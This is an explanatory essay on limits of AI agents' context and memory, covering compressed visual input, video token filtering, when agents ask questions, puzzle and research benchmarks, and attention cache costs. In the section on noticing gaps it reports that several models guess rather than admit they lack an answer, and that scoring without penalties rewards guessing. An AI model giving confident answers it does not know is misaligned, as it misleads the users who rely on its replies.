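Some of that accuracy comes from guessing. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, gave the system pages of random letters. In its smallest mode, with 64 tokens per page, accuracy was 19.8%, compared with 88% on ordinary text. When they misspelled "already" as "ayreadl", the system corrected it. Every mode they tested also failed completely on texts of 8,000 to 10,500 tokens.

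Liang and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that most of the accuracy in the compressed modes comes from the language model rather than from vision. A random letter, in upper or lower case, carries log₂(52) = 5.7 bits, while a letter of English prose carries about one, so a page of random letters contains several times as much information to fit into the same 64 tokens. An ordinary text-recognition program read 89.5% of the random text correctly, so the letters were legible. This kind of compression is risky for invoice numbers and passwords, which resemble random letters.

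Copying out a page is also easier than answering questions about it. In *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?*, Ge (2026) gave five models articles of about 5,900 tokens, as text or as pictures, and asked multiple-choice questions about them. For the four general-purpose models, Ge chose print sizes that kept the loss of accuracy small. The fifth, Glyph, which is trained to read compressed text, was run with its official settings. The cost figures assume that an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

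| Model | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from pictures | Reduction in input tokens | Growth in output tokens | Cost compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 95.1% | 92.0% | 1.78× | 2.06× | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.9% | 91.2% | 1.97× | 2.47× | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 92.7% | 88.2% | 1.36× | 2.14× | 1.26 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 91.7% | 87.0% | 1.13× | 1.53× | 1.17 |
| Glyph | 79.3% | 68.1% | 1.79× | 1.13× | 0.79 |

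The savings are far below tenfold, and every model wrote more before answering. Let *P* be the input tokens and *D* the output tokens when the model reads text, and let *w* be the price of an output token relative to an input token. Pictures divide the input by *c* and multiply the output by *r*, so they save money only if

(1 − 1/*c*) / (*r* − 1) > *wD* / *P*.

For Kimi-K3, the left side is 0.41 and Ge's figures imply a right side of about 0.24, so pictures are cheaper than the text they replace. For Qwen, the left side is 0.23 and the right side is about 0.59, so pictures cost more.

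The models lose accuracy mainly because they use words less well when the words come as pictures, even though they can read them. When Ge asked Qwen to copy out the same pictures, it got 98.7% of the words. When Kimi-K3 received its own copy as text, its accuracy and the length of its reasoning returned to what they had been with the original text. *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks with the same result. This looks like a gap in training, and its size varies a lot between models. On a retrieval test with 128,000 tokens of text, pictures lowered Kimi-K3's score from 96.0 to 77.7 but DeepSeek's only from 93.3 to 90.7.

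One compromise is to compress everything and then recover the exact wording where it matters. *SEER* (2026) does this by picking out the pages relevant to a question and extracting text only from those. But the extraction adds output. Ge notes that *SEER* was slower than a simpler method because it produced 381 tokens per answer instead of 8.

### Leaving out what hasn't changed

Developers can cut more tokens from video than from text. Pictures made up 92.3% of the input tokens in the audio-video tests examined in *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026), and most frames closely resemble the one before. Developers can merge neighbouring tokens, as DeepSeek-OCR does regardless of what the picture contains, or remove tokens that add little.

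*ViCoStream* (2026), which its developers say can process more than 100 frames per second, divides the video into short chunks, keeps the first frame of each, and drops a patch from the later frames if it looks much the same throughout the chunk. With ten-second chunks, the unchanged desktop would take three frames, or 750 tokens, instead of 15,000. *Adaptive Tokenisation Via Temporal Redundancy Masking And Latent Inpainting* (2026) keeps only the first frame of the whole video in full, then uses more tokens when there is more movement in the scene and fewer when there is less. The desktop would then take about 250 tokens. *StreamEMS* (2026) uses another such filter, with its threshold set to remove about 80% of the tokens.

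These filters detect changes in pixels, which only roughly match changes in information. Scrolling down a page changes nearly every patch, though most of the text has only moved. A price that changes from $1,000 to $7,000 alters part of a single patch, and a filter with a loose threshold could discard that patch. Live video makes the choice harder because the system has to decide what to keep from each frame as it arrives, without knowing which frames or questions will come next, as *Think in Sets for Streaming Video Token Compression* (2026) explains.

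Another approach, closer to how the human eye works, is to vary the resolution. *VideoChat3* (2026) processes video at a low resolution of at most 224 by 224 pixels per frame. When the model detects a sign that something may need a response, the limit rises to 448 by 448, four times as many pixels.

The best evidence that selective viewing can save tokens without losing accuracy comes from Google. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a mode in which the model decides which parts of a recording to load, at what speed, and whether to use the pictures, the sound or the transcript. According to PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%* (2026), tokens per question on one test of long videos fell from 397,600 to 47,700, while accuracy rose from 87.5% to 88.5%. On a test of complex reasoning, tokens fell by 58% and accuracy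 rose from 73.7% to 79.0%.

Google chose and ran these tests, and its baseline model took in one frame every second, which is wasteful for long videos. It reports that costs fell by up to 66%, less than the 88% drop in tokens. PPC Land suspects this is because the model reads less but reasons more, as Ge's models did with pictures of text. Google published no timings, and it still recommends fixed sampling for short clips that need a quick answer.

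### Which part of the claim survives

Google's mode works on recordings, which the model can go back to, but watching live is harder. *MOSS-Video-Preview* (2026) points out that streaming models usually stop taking in frames while they write a reply, so they can't react to a change until they have finished. Its own model keeps taking in frames as it replies. It also decides when to stay silent, since otherwise it would describe the same still scene over and over.

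The "eyeballs" claim is therefore strongest on continuity. Most agents still work from separate screenshots, and using a top model to watch a screen all day at readable resolution would be very expensive. But research systems already skip unchanged patches, process more detail when something happens, and keep processing video while they reply. None of this requires a model whose weights change as it works. The remaining task, combining these abilities in a strong model at a resolution high enough to read a screen, looks like an engineering problem.

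The evidence gives less support to Bethke's stronger claim, that clear perception solves most of a task. CL-bench gives models all the information they need as text, yet GPT-5.1 solved fewer than a quarter of its tasks.

The billing agent missed the lawsuit because it had no access to the lunch conversation about it, not because it couldn't have processed the audio. Gemini models use 25 tokens per second of sound, so the ten-minute conversation would have taken 15,000 tokens, the same as 30 seconds of an unchanged desktop. Eight hours of office talk would take 720,000 tokens and fit in a million-token window. But even with a recording of the whole day, the agent would have had to find the ten minutes that mattered.

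## How models choose what to look at

Finding context takes four decisions: noticing that something is missing, choosing where to look, judging whether the result is enough, and stopping. To look for the lunch conversation in a day's recording, for example, an agent would first have to suspect that the recording held something it needed. It can be hard to tell from outside which decision went wrong, because an agent merges the two accounts whether it never suspects a gap, searches the wrong folder, or stops at the first plausible file.

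### What a question is worth

Decision theory has a standard for these choices. The value of information, which the engineer Ronald Howard described in 1966, is how much better someone can expect to do with an answer than without it. If *U*(*a*) is the payoff of an action *a*, and *o* is a possible answer, then

value = Σ P(*o*) × max E[*U*(*a*) | *o*] − max E[*U*(*a*)].

The first term is the value the agent can expect from the best action after each possible answer, averaged over the answers. The second is the highest value it can expect if it acts now. Asking is worthwhile if the difference is larger than the value lost by asking.

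Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging the duplicate accounts would save the billing team $1,000. There is a 5% chance that some pair has to stay separate, in which case merging does $10,000 of damage. Leaving the accounts alone gains and loses nothing. Merging without asking is worth

0.95 × $1,000 − 0.05 × $10,000 = $450.

If the agent first asks a colleague who knows whether merging is safe, it merges in the 95% of cases where it is and holds off in the rest, for an expected value of 0.95 × $1,000 = $950. The answer is therefore worth $500, so the agent should ask if interrupting the colleague costs $50. But a hundred such questions a day would cost $5,000, so it shouldn't ask about everything.

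The result depends on the 5% estimate. If the agent puts the chance of a deliberate duplicate at 0.1%, the answer is worth only $10 and the agent has no reason to ask. An agent could do this arithmetic correctly and still merge the accounts, because it had no indication that a customer might want two.

### Noticing a gap

When a model declines to answer a question because it doesn't know the answer, that is one sign that it notices gaps in its knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 hard factual questions that models answer from memory. The main score adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely right than wrong.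 On a test with no penalty for wrong answers, a guess earns *p* points on average, so any chance of being right raises the expected score. This gives developers a reason to train models that guess.

The firm also reports how often each model guessed instead of declining when it couldn't answer a question correctly. In autumn 2026 that rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If Astra and Argon each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, Astra would give about 24 wrong answers and Argon fewer than two.

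A model can have a low rate and still know little. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed around September was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declines to answer almost every question. The type of network doesn't fix the rate either. Artificial Analysis found that the rate fell from 92% to 51% when OpenAI moved to GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. The habit is probably a product of training, since it changed that much in one release and a rival has nearly eliminated it.

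These figures are harder to interpret for agents, which can search instead of guessing or declining. A model that guesses without tools might well search when it has them, and its harness can require a search before every answer. Still, a model that often answers without the knowledge it needs will probably skip some searches too. The test also leaves out the harder part of noticing missing knowledge, because each question names the fact the model may lack. The billing agent would have to think of checking whether two of a customer's subsidiaries are suing each other without being asked.

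### Whether models ask

Several studies from 2025 tested whether models request missing information. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang) gave models problems with one fact missing and a list of questions to choose from. The best models did well on school mathematics but chose the right question only 40–50% of the time in logic and planning, even on problems they could solve when given every fact. In the planning problems, they seldom chose "not sure" when they had that option.

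In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed details from real bug reports and let coding agents question a simulated user. The agents had trouble telling incomplete reports from complete ones. When they did ask, they got useful answers, and performance rose by up to 74% compared with working alone. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues revealed a task's instructions a piece at a time and found that performance fell by 39% on average across 15 models. The models tended to make assumptions early about the missing details and keep them after the real instructions arrived.

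All those models are out of date, and the evidence on current ones is thinner. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects early reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra. The research firm SemiAnalysis scored the model at 37.6% on the alignment part of a workplace test, four times the previous best, largely because it asked for permission before acting in healthcare and insurance tasks. Yet Mowshowitz thinks the model is very bad at working out what its user wants, and most of the users he quotes were unhappy with it. The two reports are compatible, because an agent can learn to ask for permission before any risky step without suspecting that a particular fact is missing.

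### Learning the rules of a game by playing it

Sometimes an agent has nobody to ask and nothing to look up, so it has to learn by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests this with small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge is little help. They are turn-based, so nothing moves while the player thinks. Each game has several levels, and the later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

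The score measures how much experience a player needs. For each level, the designers take the number of actions *h* that a fairly efficient person used on a first attempt and compare it with the number *a* that the model used. The level score is

(*h* / *a*)²,

with a cap so that one lucky shortcut can't inflate the total. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. Later levels count for more. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes before each move.

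The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

In March 2026, the best models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The designers stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human. A level finished just before that limit still earns 4%, so these models must have failed nearly every level. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz.

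Most of that improvement came on a setup that is the same for every company, so the models themselves must have improved a great deal. Training on similar games may explain part of the improvement. The foundation believes that developers' models had trained on huge numbers of puzzles resembling its two earlier tests, whether or not anyone intended it, and something similar could have happened here. To limit this, the foundation made the hidden games differ from the 25 public ones.

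Vision may have been part of what made the original games difficult, as supporters of the "eyeballs" claim would expect. *DiG-bench* (2026) replaced the grids in five of the public games with short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of these versions, though it had scored 0.4% on the hidden games. But the public games are easier than the hidden ones, and the text versions could only approximate puzzles whose logic is spatial.

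The foundation argues that perception wasn't the obstacle. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% on the same grids with a harness built at Duke University. But the harness let the model run code on its record of the game, which may have made the grids easier to interpret. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

### What the standard setup discarded

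OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two causes in the official harness for the company's models doing so badly on games that looked easy for them. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once the total passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could look back over about 42 screens at most.

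OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning from one move to the next and used compaction to summarise old history instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize now reports scores on a standard setup, where the model keeps whatever it chooses to write in its notes, and on one that uses each company's own memory features. The results for GPT-6 Astra in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* show how much this matters:

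| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model scored higher at its lowest effort on the adapted setup than at its highest effort on the standard one, so extra reasoning did not make up for losing earlier reasoning. One possible explanation for the oddly low score at low effort is that a model without private reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the standard setup keeps.

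Forgetting also makes a run more expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's run cost $24,200 on the standard setup and $4,100 on the adapted one. If each run covered the 55 games in the set ARC Prize uses for such models, the cost per game was about $440 and $75, respectively. ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

Whether the adapted score is fair depends on what the test is for. A score from a harness written for these particular games would mostly reflect the skill of whoever wrote it, and the Duke harness failed on a game its builders hadn't seen. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, rules out such harnesses but accepts general settings that any customer can switch on. OpenAI's two settings aren't specific to games, and they helped on hidden ones.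 ARC Prize still expects that an artificial general intelligence could manage with the standard setup, although a person who lost their reasoning after every move would probably play badly too.

The comparison is strong evidence for the implementation view, at least over the length of a game. The weights were the same in both setups, so the apparent inability to explore was largely a failure to retain context, which two settings fixed. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed most of the test with both settings on, so a better model was also necessary.

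Comparing models requires knowing which setup produced each score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% with the standard setup and GPT-6.2 at 100% with the adapted one. Gemini 4 Carbon, at 99.09%, and Claude Fable 5.2, at 97.72%, are now close to the maximum too.

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the adapted setup, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games. The model wrote the rules and positions in its own compressed notation and planned from that. But unlike office work, the games are deterministic, have fixed goals, and let players discover everything they need by pressing the keys.

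### Choosing experiments

Research is a harder case because each experiment can take hours of computing time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The model being tested only designs experiments and interprets the results. A second agent, the same in every run, writes the code and runs it on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four experts, at least two per problem, worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each problem is the baseline.

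The test compares how much computing a model and an expert each need to reach the same result. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead, though some of its score may come from leaked information, and that the writer Gwern sees serious problems with the test.

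Researchers learn little from an experiment whose result they could have predicted, so good prediction saves compute. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from guessing that the score won't change and the minimum that random variation allows. When a harness made Claude Opus 5 think for longer between experiments, the model often wrote down a prediction and the conditions under which it would abandon the experiment. Its efficiency rose by 38%, though the interval around that estimate includes a small loss.

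The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first repeated the same run to measure how much the score varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, a change that does nothing will appear to improve the score by half a point or more about one time in five, and a researcher who doesn't check will build on it. Fable 5.1 also seldom abandoned an idea partway through an experiment unless the code had a fault.

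TasteVal's problems have a quick, reliable score, unlike most work. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, and Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts had seen the scoring method. In almost every run, the model built its own test, often from public data chosen to resemble the hidden data. This is sensible, but a test based on a wrong guess about what counts as success would misdirect every later experiment.

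The researchers also chose the problems, so TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can tell which questions are worth asking. Anthropic tried to measure this with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers 60% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and another researcher would agree about 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the model's score is barely distinguishable from chance. Agreement with researchers is also an imperfect measure, since nobody ran the experiments to see which proposal was better.

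### What nobody wrote down

In all these tests, the agent can reach the missing information, but at work much of it is out of reach. Julian Orr's *Talking About Machines* (1996) describes the Xerox photocopier technicians he spent time with as an anthropologist in the 1980s. Many faults weren't in the manuals, and the technicians diagnosed them by swapping stories about machines they had repaired, often over a meal. An agent with every Xerox manual and a perfect search tool would have missed these stories.

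Xerox later built Eureka, a searchable database of tips that technicians wrote for one another. Companies can make a lot of knowledge available to agents in the same way, or by recording meetings, but they won't always want to. A colleague may mention a customer's lawsuit at lunch because nobody is taking notes, and the company's lawyers may prefer that such conversations go unrecorded.

An agent can still ask people, even if it doesn't know about the lawsuit. It only needs to ask, "Is there any reason not to merge these?" If only one colleague in four knows the answer and the agent asks one at random, the question is worth a quarter of the earlier $500, or $125, which is more than the $50 it costs. But the agent needs permission to interrupt people, and they have to be willing to tell it what they would tell a colleague.

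Some knowledge will go unsaid even then, because people can't always explain what they have learned by watching. An agent might learn it by watching too, but it would have to keep the cases it had seen, or what it had learned from them, until the next case came up.

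## Why a long working memory is expensive

An agent that learns by watching has to keep what it saw until a later task requires it. The simplest place to keep it is the context window. But because of attention, every token in the window adds to the computation needed to produce each later token, and takes up fast memory on the chips for as long as the session runs.

### Queries, keys and values

A transformer represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, which each layer updates in turn. The layer multiplies the list by three sets of weights to get three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query represents what earlier text is relevant to the token, the key is what other tokens' queries are compared with, and the value is the information the token contributes when they match.

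To update the current token, the layer multiplies its query by the key of each earlier token, number by number, and adds up the products. The result is a score, *q*·*k*. The layer turns the scores into attention weights and takes the weighted average of the values:

output = Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = e^(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*) / Σ e^(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*).

Here *d* is the length of a key, and dividing by its square root stops longer keys from producing larger scores. In "the agent merged the accounts because it was in a hurry", the query for "it" should match the key for "agent". If "agent", "accounts" and "merged" have scaled scores of 3, 1 and 0, and we ignore the other words, their weights are 84%, 11% and 4%, so "it" receives mostly the value of "agent". Each layer runs many of these calculations, called heads, in parallel with different learned weights.

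For each new token, every head computes one score for each token so far, including the new one, so the computation per token grows in proportion to the length of the text. The total for *n* tokens is 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 scores per head, which roughly quadruples when the text doubles in length. A million tokens require about 500 billion scores in every head of every layer.

In short texts, attention accounts for little of the computation, because the model also does a fixed amount of work for each token. A model with 70 billion weights does one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 140 billion operations per token. If it has 80 layers, with 64 heads per layer and keys and values of 128 numbers each, attention adds 2.6 million operations for every earlier token. Attention therefore equals the fixed work at about 53,000 tokens and is about 19 times as much at a million.

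### What the model has to store

The intermediate results in the KV cache are the keys and values of earlier tokens, which don't change when the model adds another. The size of the cache in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Models usually let several heads share a set of keys and values, so the 64 heads in the example might have only 8 sets between them. With 2-byte numbers, each token then takes

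2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

or about 0.33 MB. A million tokens take 328 GB, although the text itself is only about 4 MB. An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so one user's cache would fill four of these chips and part of a fifth, before leaving any room for the model's weights.

The chips also have to read the whole cache for every token they generate. On five H100s, each reading about 3.35 TB per second, this alone would take about 20 milliseconds per token. A server can read the weights once and use them for many users at once, but each user has a separate cache. This helps explain why *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) found that serving windows of 256,000 tokens costs 3.6 to 7 times as much per generated token as serving windows of 16,000.

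### From 164 gigabytes to less than one

DeepSeek publishes the weights and dimensions of its models, so anyone can repeat the calculation for a current one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 40 layers and a window of one million tokens. With the ordinary kind of cache in the example, the model would need 164 GB for a full window, but it actually needs 0.89 GB.

| Change to the cache | Bytes per token |
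|---|---|
| Ordinary cache: 40 layers, 8 key-value heads, dimension 128, 2-byte numbers | 163,840 |
| One list of 512 numbers per layer serves as key and value for every head | 40,960 |
| Layers share entries, and some entries cover two tokens | 2,560 |
| Each number takes 4 bits instead of 16, plus scale factors | 720 |
| An index for searching the cache is added | 890 |

Most of the saving comes from sharing between layers. Only four of the 40 layers store entries for the whole text, and later layers reuse them. Three of those four merge each pair of tokens into one entry, so the model stores 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries per token instead of 40. Each entry takes 288 bytes and its index key takes another 68, so the total is 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes per token. Every layer also keeps a more detailed record of the last 128 tokens, which takes about 3 MB however long the text is.

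DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much cache per token. The company can now afford to keep caches on disk for at least 72 hours, so a user who returns the next day doesn't have to pay for the model to reread everything. This works only if the text is the same from the first word onward.

The amount of computation has fallen too. Each layer uses the index to pick the 512 most relevant entries and reads only those, along with the last 128 tokens. Lengthening the text from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation for each written token by only a quarter, if a 4-bit operation counts as a quarter of a 16-bit one. The increase occurs because four layers have to score the whole text to decide what to read.

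### What the savings give up

*HySparse2* (2026) groups the ways of shrinking a cache by whether they store less per head, per stretch of text, per layer or per number. All four leave the model with fewer or coarser records to draw on. Sharing between heads is now so common that the 80-layer example already assumed it. Without it, the cache for a million tokens would take up 2.6 TB.

Merging tokens loses exact wording. The previous DeepSeek model, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), alternates between layers that merge 4 tokens into an entry and layers that merge 128. An entry for 128 tokens, or nearly a hundred words, can probably hold what a passage is about but not every invoice number in it. Designers therefore add a way to recover the detail. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model in which some layers read summaries of distant text while others can read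 the original. The summaries are also used as an index to choose which original passages those other layers read.

DeepSeek-V4's ability to find passages held steady up to 128,000 tokens and then declined. At a million tokens, its larger version scored 83.5 on a retrieval test, compared with 92.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek ran all three tests, and neither Anthropic nor Google publishes how its model stores context, so the scores don't show how much compression reduced V4's score.

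The newer DeepSeek model doesn't isolate the effect of a smaller cache either. Before the final stages of training, it scored 45.2 on a set of long-document questions, slightly above the earlier Flash model's 44.7, with a quarter of the cache. But it also has about twice as many weights, which may have offset some loss from the smaller cache. The much larger V4-Pro scored 51.5.

Another way to save memory is to limit a layer to the most recent tokens, called a sliding window. Among the models that Belcak and colleagues list, Gemma 4 31B uses windows of 1,024 tokens in some of its layers, and Step 3.7 Flash uses windows of 512. Information can travel further than one window because each layer passes on what it received from the layer below. With 40 layers and windows of 128 tokens, it could in theory travel 5,120 tokens. In practice it seems to travel a much shorter distance, since DeepSeek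 can discard these layers' records and rebuild them from only the last 128 tokens with negligible loss of quality.

Models with sliding windows therefore keep some layers that attend to the whole text. Step 3.7 Flash has one of these layers for every three with a window, so for long texts the windows reduce its cache to about a quarter of the full size at best.

Sparse attention keeps every entry but reads only some of them. On its own, this saves computation but not memory, as *KARA* (2026) points out. It can lose very little accuracy. The method in *OpenAttention* (2026) read 3% of the context and scored within 0.7 points of full attention at every length from 16,000 to 96,000 tokens. At 96,000 tokens, full attention scored 78 and three rival methods scored between 28 and 40, so accuracy depends heavily on how well the method selects which entries to read.

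Full attention scored 87 on the shortest texts, but its score fell as the texts got longer, and so did the score of *OpenAttention*'s method. Reading less of a long text takes less computation, but evidently doesn't make the text easier for the model to use.

The index can miss something relevant. If the clause that matters ranks 513th, a layer that reads 512 entries doesn't read it at all, whereas full attention would have given it at least a little weight. DeepSeek acknowledges that such errors may still do harm in cases it hasn't tested. The local rules in CL-bench look like a hard case, because little in the user's question points to them. But the model selects again for each new token and in several layers, so it has many chances to find the right rule.

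Some systems save memory by deleting entries that look unimportant. Deletion has the same weakness as a summary, since what to keep must be decided before it is clear what the model will need. Sparse attention selects entries for each query, so an entry skipped for one query can still be used for a later one. *OpenAttention* reports that deletion reduces accuracy when the memory is small.

### A memory that never grows

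Linear attention goes further and replaces the growing cache with a table of fixed size. In the simplest version, a head has a square table *S*, which starts at zero. For each token, the head adds the product of its value and key, and to look something up it multiplies the table by a query:

write: *S* ← *S* + *vk*ᵀ  read: *Sq*.

If all the keys have length one and are at right angles to one another, a query equal to one of them returns exactly the value stored with it. If the keys overlap, the query returns a mixture of stored values.

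This version can't easily replace an old fact. If a text first gives an account's status as open and later as closed, the table holds the sum of the two. Newer designs look up what the table already returns for the key, and add only the difference:

*S* ← *S* + (*v* − *Sk*)*k*ᵀ.

The same query then returns "closed". Kimi Delta Attention, from the company Moonshot, also makes old contents fade, at a separate rate for each row of the table. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compared it with a similar design that has one rate for the whole table. In models with 5 to 15 billion weights, separate rates raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 points.

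A table with keys of 128 numbers can store at most 128 arbitrary values without mixing them, but models have many such tables. A model with 60 of these layers, 32 tables per layer and 2-byte numbers would have 63 MB of working memory, regardless of the text's length. The 80-layer model uses that much for its first 192 tokens. State-space models such as Mamba also have a fixed-size memory but update it by a different rule.

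### What a fixed-size memory cannot do

A memory of *b* bits can be in at most 2^*b* different states. With a vocabulary of *D* tokens, there are *D*^*L* possible texts of length *L*. If *D*^*L* is larger than 2^*b*, at least two texts must leave the memory in the same state. The model will then write the same thing after both, so it can't copy both correctly. If every text is equally likely, its chance of making a perfect copy is at most

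2^*b* / *D*^*L*.

A memory that is only ten bits too small will therefore copy at most one text in 1,024. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved this bound in *Repeat After Me* (2024) and also showed how a two-layer transformer could copy very long texts. The transformer finds where the last few tokens it wrote appear in the input, then writes the token that follows them there.

In one experiment, small transformers and small fixed-memory models were trained to copy random letters. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as the best fixed-memory model. In another test, all the models learned to copy up to 50 letters and were then given longer strings. The fixed-memory models' accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters, while the transformers' accuracy fell gradually.

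Pretrained models showed the same gap. The researchers gave them an invented phone book and asked for one person's number. When the book had 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million weights beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, though Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting ordinary text. These models are small and old, but the experiments isolate the effect of memory well because both families had the same training data.

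But the bound doesn't explain these failures. Jelassi and colleagues note that the larger Mamba models had enough bits to hold the texts they failed to copy. The 63 MB memory has enough bits too. A random token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries 17 bits, so a million of them would take up about 2 MB, and real text could be compressed further. At the lengths that models now handle, the limit seems to be how well a model learns to encode text in its memory and recover it, rather than the number of bits.

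In another of their experiments, models had to find a short sequence in a longer string and write down what followed it. When the sequence came after the string, the fixed-memory models did badly on strings longer than those in their training. When it came first, they did perfectly, because they could store the sequence, look for a match and ignore everything else. A fixed memory may therefore be enough when a model knows in advance what it is looking for. The billing agent did not, because it heard about the merger only on the twentieth day, long after the lunch where it could have learned about the lawsuit.

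The proof therefore shows that a memory of limited size cannot recall everything perfectly. This applies to people, and to a transformer once its window is full. The proof does not show whether a limited memory could keep the things that turn out to matter, which is all most jobs require.

### Combining the two

Jelassi and colleagues recommended building hybrids, which pair a fixed-size memory with some way of looking back at the text. They compared these hybrids to human translators, who can remember only a few words exactly but can translate a whole novel if they have it in front of them.

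Large models now combine linear and full attention. Kimi-K3, Moonshot's 2026 model, has 69 layers of linear attention and 24 of full attention, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). Its predecessor used full attention in every layer. Qwen 3.6 27B and the AliceAI model also have three linear layers for each full one. The full layers still store something for every token, so the cache grows about a quarter as fast as it would with full attention in every layer. In Kimi-K3, the full layers also compress what they store.

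The mixture seems to preserve recall fairly well. On Ge's retrieval test with plain text, Kimi-K3 scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has no linear layers. Results on long tasks are harder to interpret. In DeepSeek's comparison, Kimi-K3 nearly matched Claude Opus 5 on one set of command-line tasks (88.3% against 89.1%) but scored far lower on a much harder set (12.6% against 51.8%). The linear layers probably aren't the main reason for the low score, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has none, scored 12.4% on the harder set.

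All this evidence comes from test scores. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how Kimi-K3's attention behaves at its full context length, so it is unclear how much of its recall comes from the linear layers. Not every developer uses hybrids. MiniMax used mostly linear attention in its M1 model in 2025, but its M2.7 uses full attention in every layer. No leading model relies on a fixed-size memory alone.

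### Windows have stopped growing

In 2025, Epoch AI wrote that context windows were growing 30-fold each year and suggested that very long windows might let models keep learning on the job. Its example of a modern model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a window of one million tokens. At that growth rate, leading models would have had windows of about 30 million tokens a year later.

| Model | Year | Window in tokens |
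|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (standard version) | 2023 | 8,192 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 2 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 1 million |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 200,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2026 | 256,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 1.05 million |
| Kimi-K3 | 2026 | 1 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 1 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 1 million |

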